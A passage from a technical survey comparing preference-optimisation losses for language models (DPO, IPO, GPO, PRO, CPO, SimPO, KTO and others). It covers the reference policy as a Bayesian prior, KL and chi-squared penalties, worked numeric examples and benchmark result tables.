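Changing μ can also reverse a ranking. The earlier example had a good answer (A), the same answer with a typo (B) and a different answer (C). Raters preferred A to B 99% of the time, A to C 55% and B to C 51%. If all three are sampled equally, their average win rates are 68% for A, 34% for B and 48% for C, so IPO ranks C above B even though a narrow majority prefers B. IPO ranks B above C only if A makes up less than one in 45 of the responses drawn for comparison.

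Chen, He and colleagues prove in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) that no single comparison distribution avoids such reversals for all possible preferences. The ranking does not reverse if preferences satisfy strong transitivity, which the typo example violates. Even then, drawing more of the better responses can widen the gaps between them, as in the example with the poor response C. When developers generate new comparisons with the model they are training, each round changes the next round's target. Chen and colleagues show that such loops can oscillate or collapse onto a few responses if the updates are too aggressive.

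The Bradley-Terry fit has the same error for B and C because DPO, like IPO, ranks implicit rewards by average win rate. At DPO's optimum, the derivative of the average loss is zero, which makes each response's average predicted win rate equal its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the implicit reward, so the two give the same ranking. This holds for any preferences for which DPO has a finite optimum, as long as the pairs are independent draws and the policy class is unrestricted. DPO and IPO therefore put the responses in the same order but space them differently.

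That result casts doubt on one of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' experiments. They report that, on four responses with partly circular preferences, IPO chose the response that beat all the others, while DPO chose one with a 99% win rate against a single other response. IPO's choice has an average win rate of 69%, and DPO's has 50%. If raters compare all pairs equally often, DPO's optimum must also favour IPO's choice, so the reported difference probably came from the sampling or training in that run.

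### GPO and the choice of convex function

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) generalises the loss instead of the objective. GPO has the same form as Raheja and Pochhi's general loss, the average of a convex function of the margin m. Tang and colleagues call this function f and take their examples of it from classification losses in statistics. The function must also slope downward at zero, so that training at least starts in the right direction.

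| f(m) | Known as | Curvature ÷ slope at m = 0 | Effect of a single label on the margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| log(1 + exp(−m)) | DPO | ½ | Raises it without limit |
| (m − 1)² | IPO | 1 | Holds it at 1 |
| max(0, 1 − m) | SLiC | 0 | Raises it to 1, then stops |
| exp(−m) | AdaBoost's loss | 1 | Raises it without limit |
| max(0, 1 − m)² | Truncated squared loss | 1 | Raises it to 1, then stops |
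| 1/(1 + exp(m))² | Savage loss | ½ | Raises it without limit |

IPO's target is 1 in GPO's version instead of ½, so a β of 1 there corresponds to ½ in the original. The Savage loss, which also appears in Hölder-DPO at γ = 1, is the squared error on the predicted probability and is not convex.

Tang and colleagues prove that each of these losses has an RLHF counterpart, in which developers fit a reward model with f and then maximise its reward minus the usual KL penalty. The whole family therefore shares the same KL penalty, and the losses differ in how large the fitted rewards become. When the labels are one-sided, logistic loss produces infinite rewards, which outweigh any KL penalty, while squared loss produces bounded rewards.

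SLiC's original hinge loss has no reference policy, but an imitation term keeps the model close to its starting point. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, report that a KL penalty worked about as well in earlier tests. Human raters preferred summaries from a 770-million-parameter model trained with their method to those from a 6-billion-parameter RLHF model in 66% of comparisons. But that result used pairs sampled from the model itself. When Zhao and colleagues trained on human comparisons of other models' summaries, the ranking loss fell as expected while the summaries kept getting longer. Because GPO omits the imitation term, we can learn little from its hinge loss about how well the original method restrains a policy.

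### A penalty on the dataset instead of the policy

For small margins, a Taylor expansion splits any smooth GPO loss into two parts:

E[f(m)] ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · E[m] + ½ · f″(0) · E[m²]

Because f′(0) is negative, the second term rewards the policy for favouring the winning responses. The third term penalises any margin, whichever response won, and is zero when the policy matches the reference on the compared responses. The balance between the two terms depends on the ratio of curvature to slope, |f″(0)/f′(0)|. This ratio is half as large for DPO as for squared loss, so near the reference policy, DPO at a given β behaves like GPO's squared loss at half that β, or a quarter of it in the original IPO's units.

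The approximation requires a small margin, and raising β does not shrink the margin DPO converges to. When one response is preferred 90% of the time, DPO's optimal margin is ln 9 at any β, because a larger β proportionally shrinks the difference in log ratios. The approximation is therefore reliable early in training or when preferences are nearly even, but not for the one-sided labels that cause the problem described above.

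The squared penalty also differs from the KL divergence in that it covers only responses in the dataset. Suppose the reference gives A and B a probability of 40% each and C 20%, and raters compare only A and B. A policy that gives A and B 4% each and C 92% keeps A and B equally likely, so its squared penalty is zero. Its KL divergence from the reference is 1.22, mostly because C rose from 20% to 92%. In a language model, C represents every text that no rater compared.

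The two penalties are still closely related. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL divergence equals the gradient of ½(m/β)² averaged over pairs that the current policy generates, with those pairs held fixed while differentiating. So the squared penalty would have the same effect as the KL penalty if the comparisons were always sampled from the current policy. On a fixed dataset, the two can behave differently. In a one-dimensional example using bell curves, Tang and colleagues found that the dataset penalty had several low points far from the reference, where training could get stuck.

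Tang and colleagues also measured the KL divergence and the dataset penalty while training summarisation models. The two rose together when β was large, but no longer did when β was small and the policy moved further from the reference policy. Close to the reference policy, then, the dataset penalty was a reasonable substitute for the KL divergence. In the region where they rose together, both grew about a hundredfold, the KL divergence from about 0.3 to 32 and the dataset penalty from about 0.03 to 3.2. These figures don't quite support the paper's statement that the KL divergence varied far more drastically than the dataset penalty.

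### Comparing the losses as β changes

Tang and colleagues compared all six losses on summarisation. In the first experiment, they used an 11-billion-parameter preference model both to label the training data and to judge the results, so they could treat its preferences as the true ones. They trained each policy for 20,000 steps and evaluated it every 2,000.

Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference. Plotted against KL divergence, the curves looked much the same for every loss and peaked at a similar divergence. The two squared losses did best with β at about 1, and most of the others with β at about 10. At large β, the squared losses kept the policy closest to the reference, followed by hinge loss, and the policy moved furthest under the other three.

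The theory explains why DPO needs a larger β than IPO, though the expansion implies a factor of two and the experiment found about ten. It does not explain why the exponential loss behaved like DPO despite having the same curvature ratio as squared loss. The slope of the exponential loss, like that of DPO's loss, never reaches zero, so training on a one-sided label keeps widening its margin. The behaviour of f at large margins therefore seems to matter more than its shape near zero.

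The second experiment used human labels for training, and Google's PaLM 2 compared the trained models' summaries with the starting model's on 2,000 texts. All six losses did best at a β between 0.1 and 1, so the first experiment's difference in the best β did not reappear. Their best win rates were also similar. Both experiments suggest that choosing β well matters more than choosing among these losses, at least for summarisation with models of this size.

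### Why preferred responses can lose probability

When DPO lowers the probability of both the winning and losing responses, its loss cannot correct this, because adding the same amount to both log-probabilities leaves the margin unchanged. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that IPO has the same weakness, since it controls the ratio between two responses' probabilities and not the distance of either from the reference. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO has a single optimum, but their proof requires the comparisons to cover every response the reference can produce. Comparisons for language models omit almost all of these responses, and they show in their appendix that when one response out of three is missing, infinitely many policies minimise the loss.

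Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, trace the problem to one part of DPO's loss. Suppose a share p of raters prefer the first response in a pair. Since log σ(m) − log σ(−m) = m, the pair's average DPO loss equals

−(p − ½) · m − ½ · log[σ(m) · σ(−m)]

This is an exact version of the split that the Taylor expansion approximates. Only the first term depends on the preference labels. The second term, the regulariser, is lowest when m = 0.

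The split explains why β cannot keep DPO close to the reference policy when labels are unanimous. The regulariser's slope is σ(m) − ½, which approaches ½ but never reaches it, and a unanimous label pushes in the other direction with a slope of exactly ½, so the pull towards the reference is always weaker. IPO's regulariser is quadratic, so its pull grows with the margin and eventually balances the push from any label.

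The regulariser needs no labels, so it can also cover responses that raters never compared. Guo and colleagues prove that if it covers every possible response and an optimum exists, all unlabelled responses have the same ratio of policy probability to reference probability at that optimum. Responses that win more than half their comparisons have a higher ratio, and those that win less than half have a lower one. With one winner and one loser, the winner's probability must rise above its reference value. Ordinary DPO computes the regulariser only on labelled pairs, which Guo and colleagues call an oversimplification.

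Computing it over all responses is impossible, so Proximalized Preference Optimization (PRO) treats all unlabelled responses as one "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. For preference pairs, one version of PRO amounts to DPO with extra labels that record a tie between each labelled response and the hyper response. These ties serve only to hold the policy in place and are not realistic judgments of quality, since most possible texts are gibberish.

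For their experiments, Guo and colleagues simplified the loss further by setting the hyper response's implicit reward to zero, since its probability is almost exactly 1 under both the policy and the reference. This leaves the DPO loss plus a penalty on each labelled response's own implicit reward. For a single label, this loss is lowest when the winner's implicit reward is about 0.76 and the loser's is about −0.76. Both are finite, so the change also solves the problem of unanimous labels.

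Guo and colleagues trained the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on Anthropic's HH data with β = 0.1. Under DPO, responses grew much longer during training and the win rate fell sharply, while under PRO length and win rate stayed roughly stable. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback and reported each method's best result over several values of β.

| Benchmark | DPO | PRO |
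| --- | --- | --- |
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 18.4% | 20.2% |
| AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | 19.8% | 19.6% |
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 19.2 | 29.0 |
| ARC (science questions) | 61.8 | 61.3 |

PRO's clearest advantage over DPO is on IFEval, and the two are close elsewhere. In the Mistral runs, the implicit reward of preferred responses rose and then declined steadily under DPO but stayed positive under PRO.

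Another experiment varied β and the strength of the regulariser separately. PRO can also learn from single responses that raters mark as desired or undesired, and it multiplies the regulariser by a second number, α. When Guo and colleagues discarded 99% of the desired responses in the HH data, the trained model won only 5.6% of comparisons and often produced meaningless text. Raising β tenfold and a hundredfold did not fix this, but raising α from 2.5 to 17.5 increased the win rate to 57%. This fits the slopes, because β changes how soon the regulariser reaches its maximum pull and α changes the maximum itself.

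None of this shows why the probabilities fall. A loss that doesn't change under a shared shift allows the winner's probability to rise as easily as fall. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model forgets earlier training. Other researchers point to similarity between the two responses, or to pushing down an unlikely response, which moves probability to the model's most likely one. PRO's success doesn't decide between these explanations, since a penalty that holds each response near its reference probability would limit the fall whatever the cause.

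## The reference policy as a prior

Most of the losses above pull the policy toward the reference policy, which assumes that the reference is a good place to stay near. Statisticians met a similar assumption in ridge regression, which Arthur Hoerl and Robert Kennard introduced in 1970. When two explanatory variables rise and fall together, least squares struggles to separate their effects. It may give one a large positive coefficient and the other a large negative one, and a slightly different sample can reverse the signs. To stabilise the estimates, ridge regression minimises

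Σ (y_i − x_i · b)² + k · Σ b_j²

where b is the list of coefficients and k is a positive number that the user sets. The second term makes large coefficients costly, so the estimates move toward zero and vary less.

The formula also has a Bayesian reading. If the errors are normal with variance s², and each coefficient has a normal prior with mean zero and variance t², then the ridge estimates with k = s²/t² are the most probable coefficients given the data. So a user who only wanted stable estimates has acted as if zero were the best advance guess for every coefficient. Suppose least squares gives a coefficient of 10 with a standard error of 2, and the prior has a standard deviation of 2. Shrinking toward zero gives 5. If earlier studies had found values near 8, shrinking toward 8 would give 9. The algebra works for any centre, so the user has to justify the choice separately.

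### RLHF as Bayesian updating

The optimal RLHF policy is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), which has the form of Bayes' rule, a prior times a likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the reference policy as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior. RLHF training is then a form of variational inference, because it brings the model as close as it can to that posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for the whole sequence of states an agent passes through, and traces it to earlier work on control.

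This reading gives a second reason for the KL penalty, besides reward model errors. Korbak and colleagues point out that even with a perfect reward, a model trained without the penalty would put all its probability on the highest-scoring responses. The reading also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. If the reward only rules out certain responses, a developer can sample from the posterior without any training by drawing responses from the reference and discarding the forbidden ones. But Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives little guidance on settings such as β.

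For two responses under Bradley-Terry, the update is

policy odds = reference odds × (raters' odds)^(1/β)

Lowering β from 1 to 0.1 gives the raters' odds the weight of ten independent reports of the same odds instead of one. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise says that the strength of the penalty sets the size of the update.

The parallel with ridge regression fails as data accumulate. Ridge regression's penalty matters less with more data, because each new observation adds to the sum of squared errors while k stays the same. In RLHF, the prior is a distribution over responses, not over what raters might want. More comparisons therefore make the reward estimate more precise, but the reference odds have the same weight in the formula after a million labels as after a thousand, unless the developer lowers β.

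A prior should also exclude the evidence it will be updated on. Suppose raters prefer A by 4 to 1, and the reference policy, having learned from similar judgments, already favours A by 4 to 1. At β = 1 the update gives odds of 16 to 1, so the policy answers A 94% of the time. Developers can easily cause this double counting. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* notes that some first fine-tune the reference on the winning responses from the same preference dataset. Hu and colleagues prove a related result for DPO, IPO and a wide family of similar losses. Under mild conditions, a policy that improves on prompts where the reference is poor must get worse on prompts where the reference was already ideal. Their ideal policy chooses answers in proportion to people's preferences, whereas a developer who wants only the most popular answer would welcome the more extreme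 odds.

### Testing a claimed condition on the reference policy

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO's derivation hides an assumption about the quality of the reference policy. They claim that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives only if the RLHF-optimal policy makes the preferred response likelier than the rejected one in every pair. Write d for a policy's log-ratio, log(π(y_w | x)/π(y_l | x)). The formula for the optimal policy gives

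d_opt = d_ref + (r_w − r_l)/β

where r_w and r_l are the rewards of the two responses. Their condition is therefore d_ref > −(r_w − r_l)/β for every pair.

We can test this on a pair that violates it. Suppose the reward gap is 1, β is 1, and the reference log-ratio is −3, so the reference makes the worse response 20 times as likely as the better one. RLHF's optimal log-ratio is −3 + 1 = −2. With a gap of 1, 73% of Bradley-Terry labels favour the better response. The table shows DPO's average loss on these labels and on labels that all favour the better response.

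| Policy's log-ratio | Margin | DPO loss, 73% of labels for the better response | DPO loss, all labels for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −3 (the reference) | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| −2 | 1 | 0.582 | 0.313 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.855 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 5 | 1.351 | 0.007 |

With Bradley-Terry labels, the minimum is at −2, the same value RLHF reaches. The two methods agree even though the pair violates the condition, so the condition is not necessary for agreement.

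The mistake is in the proof that the methods differ when a pair violates the condition. Yang and colleagues start from the RLHF-optimal policy, make the better response slightly more likely, and find that DPO's loss falls. But they count only the labels that favour the better response, as in the last column, whereas the other half of their proof uses labels in Bradley-Terry proportions. With one-sided labels, the same step lowers the loss for every reference policy, however good, so the argument would show that DPO never matches RLHF. They acknowledge in their appendix that the substitution in DPO's derivation is valid whichever response the optimal policy favours.

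Under both methods, the optimal policy can still make the worse response more likely than the better one. Here the raters' odds are 2.7 to 1 for the better response, but the reference policy's are 20 to 1 against it. The prior outweighs the raters' evidence, so the optimal policy makes the worse response 7.4 times as likely. A developer who finds that unacceptable can set β below one third, which makes the better response more likely.

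Finite data change the comparison. If this pair had three labels, all three would favour the better response 39% of the time. With such one-sided labels, DPO's margin and RLHF's fitted reward gap both grow without limit, which would eventually correct the ranking. Yang and colleagues compare DPO on one-sided labels with RLHF on the true reward, so the difference they find comes from the data rather than the methods.

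In practice, training may stop before the ranking reverses. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "premature satisfaction". In the example above, the weight on a label for the better response starts at 0.5, falls to 0.12 when the policy's log-ratio reaches −1, and is below 0.05 at zero. This slowdown is correct when labels are split, because the labels for the worse response have an opposing effect that balances the others at −2. With one-sided labels, a larger margin would still reduce the loss, but the policy moves toward it slowly. The effect depends on β times the reference log-ratio. At β = 0.1, a reference log-ratio of −3 leaves a weight of 0.43 when the two responses are equally likely, while one of −47 leaves less than 0.01.

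Reference log-ratios as extreme as −47 are common. Yang and colleagues measured them for Llama 3 8B Instruct on UltraFeedback data and found a standard deviation of 46.7. They report that 45.5% of pairs violate their condition at β = 0.1, but this figure relies on an average reward gap of only 0.02. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters would choose the better response just 50.5% of the time at that gap, so the scores are probably not on the Bradley-Terry scale. If the log-ratios were normally distributed and every gap were 2, about 30% of pairs would still violate the condition. Much of the spread may reflect length rather than quality, since every extra token lowers a response's total probability.

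Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that rewards making winning responses more likely than losing ones. In the resulting loss, the margin must exceed a constant times 1/π_ref(y_w | x) + 1/π_ref(y_l | x). For responses of a few hundred tokens, this threshold is enormous and would dominate the rest of the loss, so the working code presumably rescales it. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO won 26.6% of length-adjusted comparisons, compared with 25.1% for DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, CPO won 32.6%, compared with 28.9% for DPO.

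Yang and colleagues also made the reference worse on purpose by fine-tuning it on rejected responses from 20% to 40% of the data. They then trained on the rest. DPO won 15% to 17% of length-adjusted comparisons, and CPO won 24% to 28%. CPO had won 34% with the original reference and the same judge, so its win rate fell too. They don't give the matching figure for DPO, so we can't tell which method lost more. Both methods also started training from the damaged model, so some of the harm could come from the bad starting point rather than from the reference policy's role in the loss.

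### Why preferred responses often stay less likely

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measured how often trained models give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. This ranking accuracy was below 60% for most models across several preference datasets. On one dataset, four public models trained with DPO or RLHF ranked 40% to 42% of pairs correctly by total probability, and 53% or 54% by average log-probability per token. Under the odds formula above, perfect training would give each of these models a median ranking accuracy of at least 93% over different values of β.

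The prior alone therefore doesn't explain the low accuracy, because the posterior would rank most of these pairs correctly. But the ideal figures are probably too high. When all raters agreed on a pair, the researchers used a preference just under 100%, which overcomes almost any reference policy, even though a handful of raters often agree by chance.

Progress was also slow when the researchers trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on Anthropic's HH data. When the loss on held-out data reached its lowest point, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference ranked wrongly. To correct a pair, DPO must bring the pair's loss below log(1 + exp(−βc)), where c is the reference's log-ratio in favour of the rejected response. At β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.693 and must fall below 0.554 if c is 3, but below 0.009 if c is 47.

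However, ranking accuracy is a doubtful measure of quality. Preferred responses tend to be longer, which lowers their total probability, and a model can give good answers while assigning each one a low probability. In the Pythia run, ranking accuracy at first rose together with the win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's responses. Later, as the model moved further from the reference, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell.

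DPO's loss is better suited to a different target, contextual preference accuracy. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, define this as how often the policy raises the preferred response's probability relative to the other one, compared with the reference. They note that the preferred response can still be the less likely of the two. For example, moving the odds against it from 20 to 1 down to 7.4 to 1 counts as a success. They show that contextual preference accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most √(2 × excess loss), where excess loss is the gap between the policy's loss and the lowest that any predictor could reach. An excess of 0.005 therefore means a shortfall of at most 10 percentage points.

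### Responses that the reference rarely produces

A reference policy can also be a poor guide because the data contain little information about the responses that matter. In *The Importance of Online Data*, discussed in the first section, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) study data sampled from the reference. DPO then needs every policy under consideration to make each response at most C times as likely as the reference does, for some constant C. RLHF needs such a bound only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference, because it can measure and control that divergence on its own samples. DPO cannot do this, and its policy can end up with an infinite KL divergence from the reference.

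For a language model, C is always finite because the reference gives every response some probability, but for long responses it can be too large for the guarantee to be meaningful. Limiting the KL divergence doesn't fully solve this. A policy with a divergence of 1 can produce, 1% of the time, a response that is about e^100 times as likely as it was under the reference. The divergence averages the log of the ratio, so a rare but extreme departure adds little to it. If the reward for that response is mistakenly high, the KL penalty will not prevent the policy from exploiting the error.

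Song and colleagues therefore add to DPO a KL penalty computed on fresh samples from the model, which needs no extra labels. On summarisation, their method had a higher win rate than DPO and stayed closer to the reference policy. They also explain why a fall in the probabilities of all the compared responses can be benign. If those responses are all mediocre, a network that generalises well may move probability from them to better responses that nobody compared. A network that generalises badly can move it to worse ones.

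Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak. They measure a policy's coverage by the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own responses. This average minus 1 is the chi-squared divergence, so penalising that divergence directly discourages poor coverage. Their method, χPO, combines the chi-squared and KL penalties. The number of comparisons it needs to match a given policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, not on the worst-covered policy the network could represent. The guarantee assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and pairs drawn from the reference. Huang and colleagues prove that a simpler fix, adding an imitation term to DPO, lacks this guarantee unless the policy class has a convexity property that language models don't have.

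Both KL and chi-squared penalties are f-divergences. Hu and colleagues describe f-DPO, which replaces the logarithm in DPO's implicit reward with f′(z), where z is π/π_ref and f is the function that defines the divergence. The choice of divergence can greatly change the optimal policy. Suppose the reference gives A a probability of 1% and B 99%, A's reward is 5 higher than B's, and β is 1. The optimal policies are then as follows.

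| Penalty | Implicit reward at β = 1 | Optimal probability of A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL (π and π_ref exchanged) | −1/z | 80% |
| KL, as in DPO | log z | 60% |
| KL plus chi-squared, as in χPO | z + log z | 4.4% |

A reward gap of 5 means that raters choose A over B more than 99% of the time, yet χPO's policy rarely produces A. This caution may be sensible if pairs come from the reference policy, since only about 20 in every 1,000 would compare A with B and the estimated gap could be badly wrong. If the estimate is reliable, however, χPO makes too little use of it. Lowering β to 0.1 raises χPO's probability of A to 46%, whereas the KL penalty at the same β makes A virtually certain.

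The KL penalty in DPO is also the only one of the three that makes the optimal policy a Bayesian posterior. The odds between two responses then depend only on their own rewards and reference probabilities, whereas under the other two penalties they also depend on what other responses are available. Someone who adopts χPO for its guarantee can therefore no longer interpret the reference policy as a prior.

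### Moving or dropping the reference policy

Other methods change the reference instead of the penalty. Trust-Region DPO (TR-DPO) updates the reference during training to follow the policy. Suppose a developer trains to the optimum, makes the result the new reference, and trains on the same comparisons again. Each round adds (r_w − r_l)/β to the log-ratio, so n rounds give the same result as one round with β divided by n. In the test above, the log-ratio would go from −3 to −2, −1, 0 and then 1. In Bayesian terms, each new round uses the posterior as the prior and counts the same evidence again. Repeating the training this way corrects a bad reference, but it also lets errors in the reward move the policy further.

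HyPO, a method from Yuan and colleagues, keeps the reference only where it agrees with the label, by replacing the reference log-ratio with zero whenever it is negative. This was meant to help where the reference is wrong. Better references don't eliminate such cases. About 45% of UltraFeedback pairs still had a negative log-ratio under a reference that Yuan and colleagues had aligned beforehand. But whether HyPO ignores the reference depends on which response each label names as the winner. In the test above, it ignores the reference for the 73% of labels that favour the better response and keeps it for the other 27%. Its loss is lowest at a log-ratio of about 0.58, which puts the better response ahead but isn't the posterior for either the original reference or a neutral one. Where a label is wrong and the reference was right, HyPO discards the useful information, as Yuan and colleagues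 acknowledge.

SimPO removes the reference altogether. As Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, describe it, SimPO scores a response by its average log-probability per token and requires the winner to lead by a target γ. With |y| for the number of tokens in a response, its loss for one pair is

−log σ((β/|y_w|) · log π(y_w | x) − (β/|y_l|) · log π(y_l | x) − γ)

Yuan and colleagues compared these methods on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives length-adjusted win rates.

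| Starting model | DPO | TR-DPO | SimPO | HyPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, base | 22.6% | 24.9% | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 35.1% | 36.5% | 38.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 24.3% | 31.8% | 30.7% | 34.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 40.9% | 46.7% | 46.0% | 49.5% |

Each alternative beats DPO in every row, so good results on this benchmark don't require a reference that is fixed and always applied. HyPO's lead overstates the value of ignoring a wrong reference, because these runs also added a target margin and used a reference already trained with SimPO. Without those two additions, HyPO kept only about half of its advantage over DPO on the Llama models. Yang and colleagues tested a similar clipped reference, which scored 24% against CPO's 34%.

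### The prior that SimPO implies

Dropping the reference from DPO's loss, without SimPO's other changes, is the same as using a reference that makes every response equally likely, so gibberish is as plausible in advance as good prose. This uniform reference plays the role of zero in ridge regression, which is the value toward which the penalty pulls the coefficients.

SimPO divides a response's log-probability by its length, so it compares responses by their average log-probability per token. If raters split evenly on every pair of responses, the loss is lowest when all responses have the same average. If this holds for every possible text, the policy picks each token, including the one that ends the response, uniformly at random. DPO would return the reference policy in the same case.

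When preferences do exist, SimPO generally has no fixed prior. If γ is zero, Bradley-Terry holds and all responses have n tokens, the optimal policy is proportional to exp(n · r/β), which is the RLHF optimum with a uniform reference and a penalty of β/n. If only the lengths differ, a given difference in reward changes the log-probability of a long response more than that of a short one, so no single reference policy and β can reproduce the optimal policy for every reward. A positive target γ takes SimPO further from a Bayesian reading, because the fitted gap no longer equals the log-odds. With γ = 1, for example, the fitted gap is 1.65 when the true log-odds are 1.

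In practice, SimPO models don't produce random text, because they start from a trained language model and usually see the data only once. The starting model therefore acts as the prior, and the learning rate and number of steps set its strength. Similarly, stopping a least-squares fit early leaves the coefficients closer to their starting values. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that an explicit KL penalty in RLHF often changes little compared with stopping at the same divergence. In one experiment it cites, the penalty raised the reward model's score at a given divergence but did not raise the true reward.

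This substitute for a prior does not stop the probability of winning responses from falling. Afanasyev and Iov point out that this can happen with SimPO, just as it can with DPO. Their method, SLIME, also has no reference policy, but it adds a term that directly raises the probability of the winning response and another that keeps the tokens of rejected responses from becoming too unlikely.

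## Whether a loss must match a theory of human choice

DPO derives its loss from the Bradley-Terry model, a theory of how raters choose. Two unifying frameworks lead to opposite conclusions about how much such theories matter. According to the first, successful losses work partly because they mirror biases in human judgement. According to the second, a DPO-like loss is compatible with almost any theory of choice, so researchers don't have to pick one.

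### Losses modelled on human biases

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, describes how people judge risky outcomes. They judge an outcome z by how far it lies above or below a reference point z₀. In the 1992 version its value is

(z − z₀)^0.88 for a gain, and −2.25 · (z₀ − z)^0.88 for a loss

where both numbers are medians from experiments with monetary gambles. The exponent makes people less sensitive to each extra dollar as they move away from z₀ in either direction, so the curve is S-shaped. The factor of 2.25 is loss aversion. Leaving aside the theory's separate treatment of probabilities, someone with these values would accept a coin flip that could lose $100 only if it could also win about $250.

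Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, argue that DPO and some other alignment losses already contain such biases. They define a family of human-aware losses (HALOs). Apart from a constant, a HALO is an average over the data of terms of the form

a · v(r(x, y) − E[r(x, y′)])

Here r is an implicit reward, v is any non-decreasing function, and a is a nonzero number that does not depend on the policy. The reference point E is the average implicit reward over some chosen distribution of responses y′. In DPO, y is the winner, the reference point is the loser's implicit reward, v is log σ, and a is −1.

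This definition is much wider than prospect theory, because v need not be S-shaped or loss-averse. With v = −f, every GPO loss that never rises with the margin is a HALO, including the hinge loss and AdaBoost's exponential loss. IPO's squared loss does not fit this way, because it rises again once the margin passes its target.

DPO shows a kind of loss aversion. Compared with a margin of zero, a margin of 3 raises log σ by 0.64 and a margin of −3 lowers it by 2.36. But any nonlinear convex loss that falls as the margin grows has this asymmetry. Logistic regression has it even when classifying email as spam, so we can't infer anything about raters from the asymmetry.

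Ethayarajh and colleagues tested whether it matters that a loss is a HALO. They trained seven Pythia and Llama models, of 1.4 to 30 billion parameters, with two HALOs and two other methods. The HALOs were DPO and an offline version of PPO (the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF) that gave every winner a reward of +1 and every loser −1. The others were SLiC and conditional fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate both good and bad answers, each preceded by a marker that labels it good or bad. With GPT-4 as the judge, the HALOs did at least as well at every size, though the difference was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. The other two losses fall outside the definition because they contain no reference policy, so the experiment tests the value of a reference policy at least as much as that of matching human psychology.

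### KTO's reference point and weights

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) is a HALO built on purpose from prospect theory. It learns from single responses that someone has marked desirable or undesirable. Because the exponent in the original curve made training unstable, Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the curve with a sigmoid, which is also S-shaped. Writing s for log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), the loss is

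desirable: λ_D · [1 − σ(β(s − z₀))]

undesirable: λ_U · [1 − σ(β(z₀ − s))]

KTO sets the reference point z₀ to the KL divergence of the policy from the reference policy, assuming that people judge a response against everything the model might have written. For a policy that is optimal for some reward r, s equals r/β − log Z(x), and z₀ is the average of s over the policy's own responses. So β(s − z₀) is the response's reward minus the policy's average reward, and log Z(x) cancels even though there is only one response. KTO therefore treats a response as "desirable" if it is better than the model's average response to that prompt.

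Sampling enough responses to compute z₀ is too slow in practice, so KTO pairs each prompt in a batch with a response to a different prompt, averages s over these mismatched pairs, and uses zero if the average is negative. These responses are not sampled from the policy, so the cancellation is no longer exact. Training also holds z₀ fixed when computing gradients, so the reference point changes how much weight an example gets but does not itself pull the policy back toward the reference model.

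The weights λ_D and λ_U take the place of loss aversion. If a share q of raters mark a response desirable, its average loss is a constant plus

[λ_U(1 − q) − λ_D · q] · σ(β(s − z₀))

With z₀ fixed, training keeps raising the response's probability if q exceeds λ_U/(λ_D + λ_U) and keeps lowering it otherwise. This approval threshold is 50% with equal weights, the default, and would be 69% with a human loss aversion of 2.25. With equal weights, training raises the probability of a response that 51% of raters approve as well as one that 99% approve, with no natural stopping point in either case.

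### What the KTO experiments support

After ordinary fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though Ethayarajh and colleagues had split each preference pair into two examples. Without fine-tuning first, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, but there was no significant difference on the Pythia models. On Llama 7B, KTO still matched or beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable examples and raised λ_D to compensate. In a human evaluation of Mistral 7B models, with 214 comparisons for each method, raters preferred KTO's answers to the dataset's own 73% of the time, compared with 62% for DPO's answers.

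Splitting pairs requires an assumption that the label does not support, because the losing answer is labeled "undesirable" even if both answers were good. Ethayarajh and colleagues call this naive, but the results suggest that it did little harm on these datasets.

They also varied the shape of the loss while training a Mistral 7B model on UltraFeedback. The table gives scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks.

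| Loss | GSM8K | BBH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
| KTO, standard | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO, undesirable examples weighted double | 47.0 | 30.5 |
| KTO, desirable examples weighted double | 43.0 | 45.3 |
| KTO, z₀ set to zero | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, log σ as the value function | 42.5 | 43.2 |
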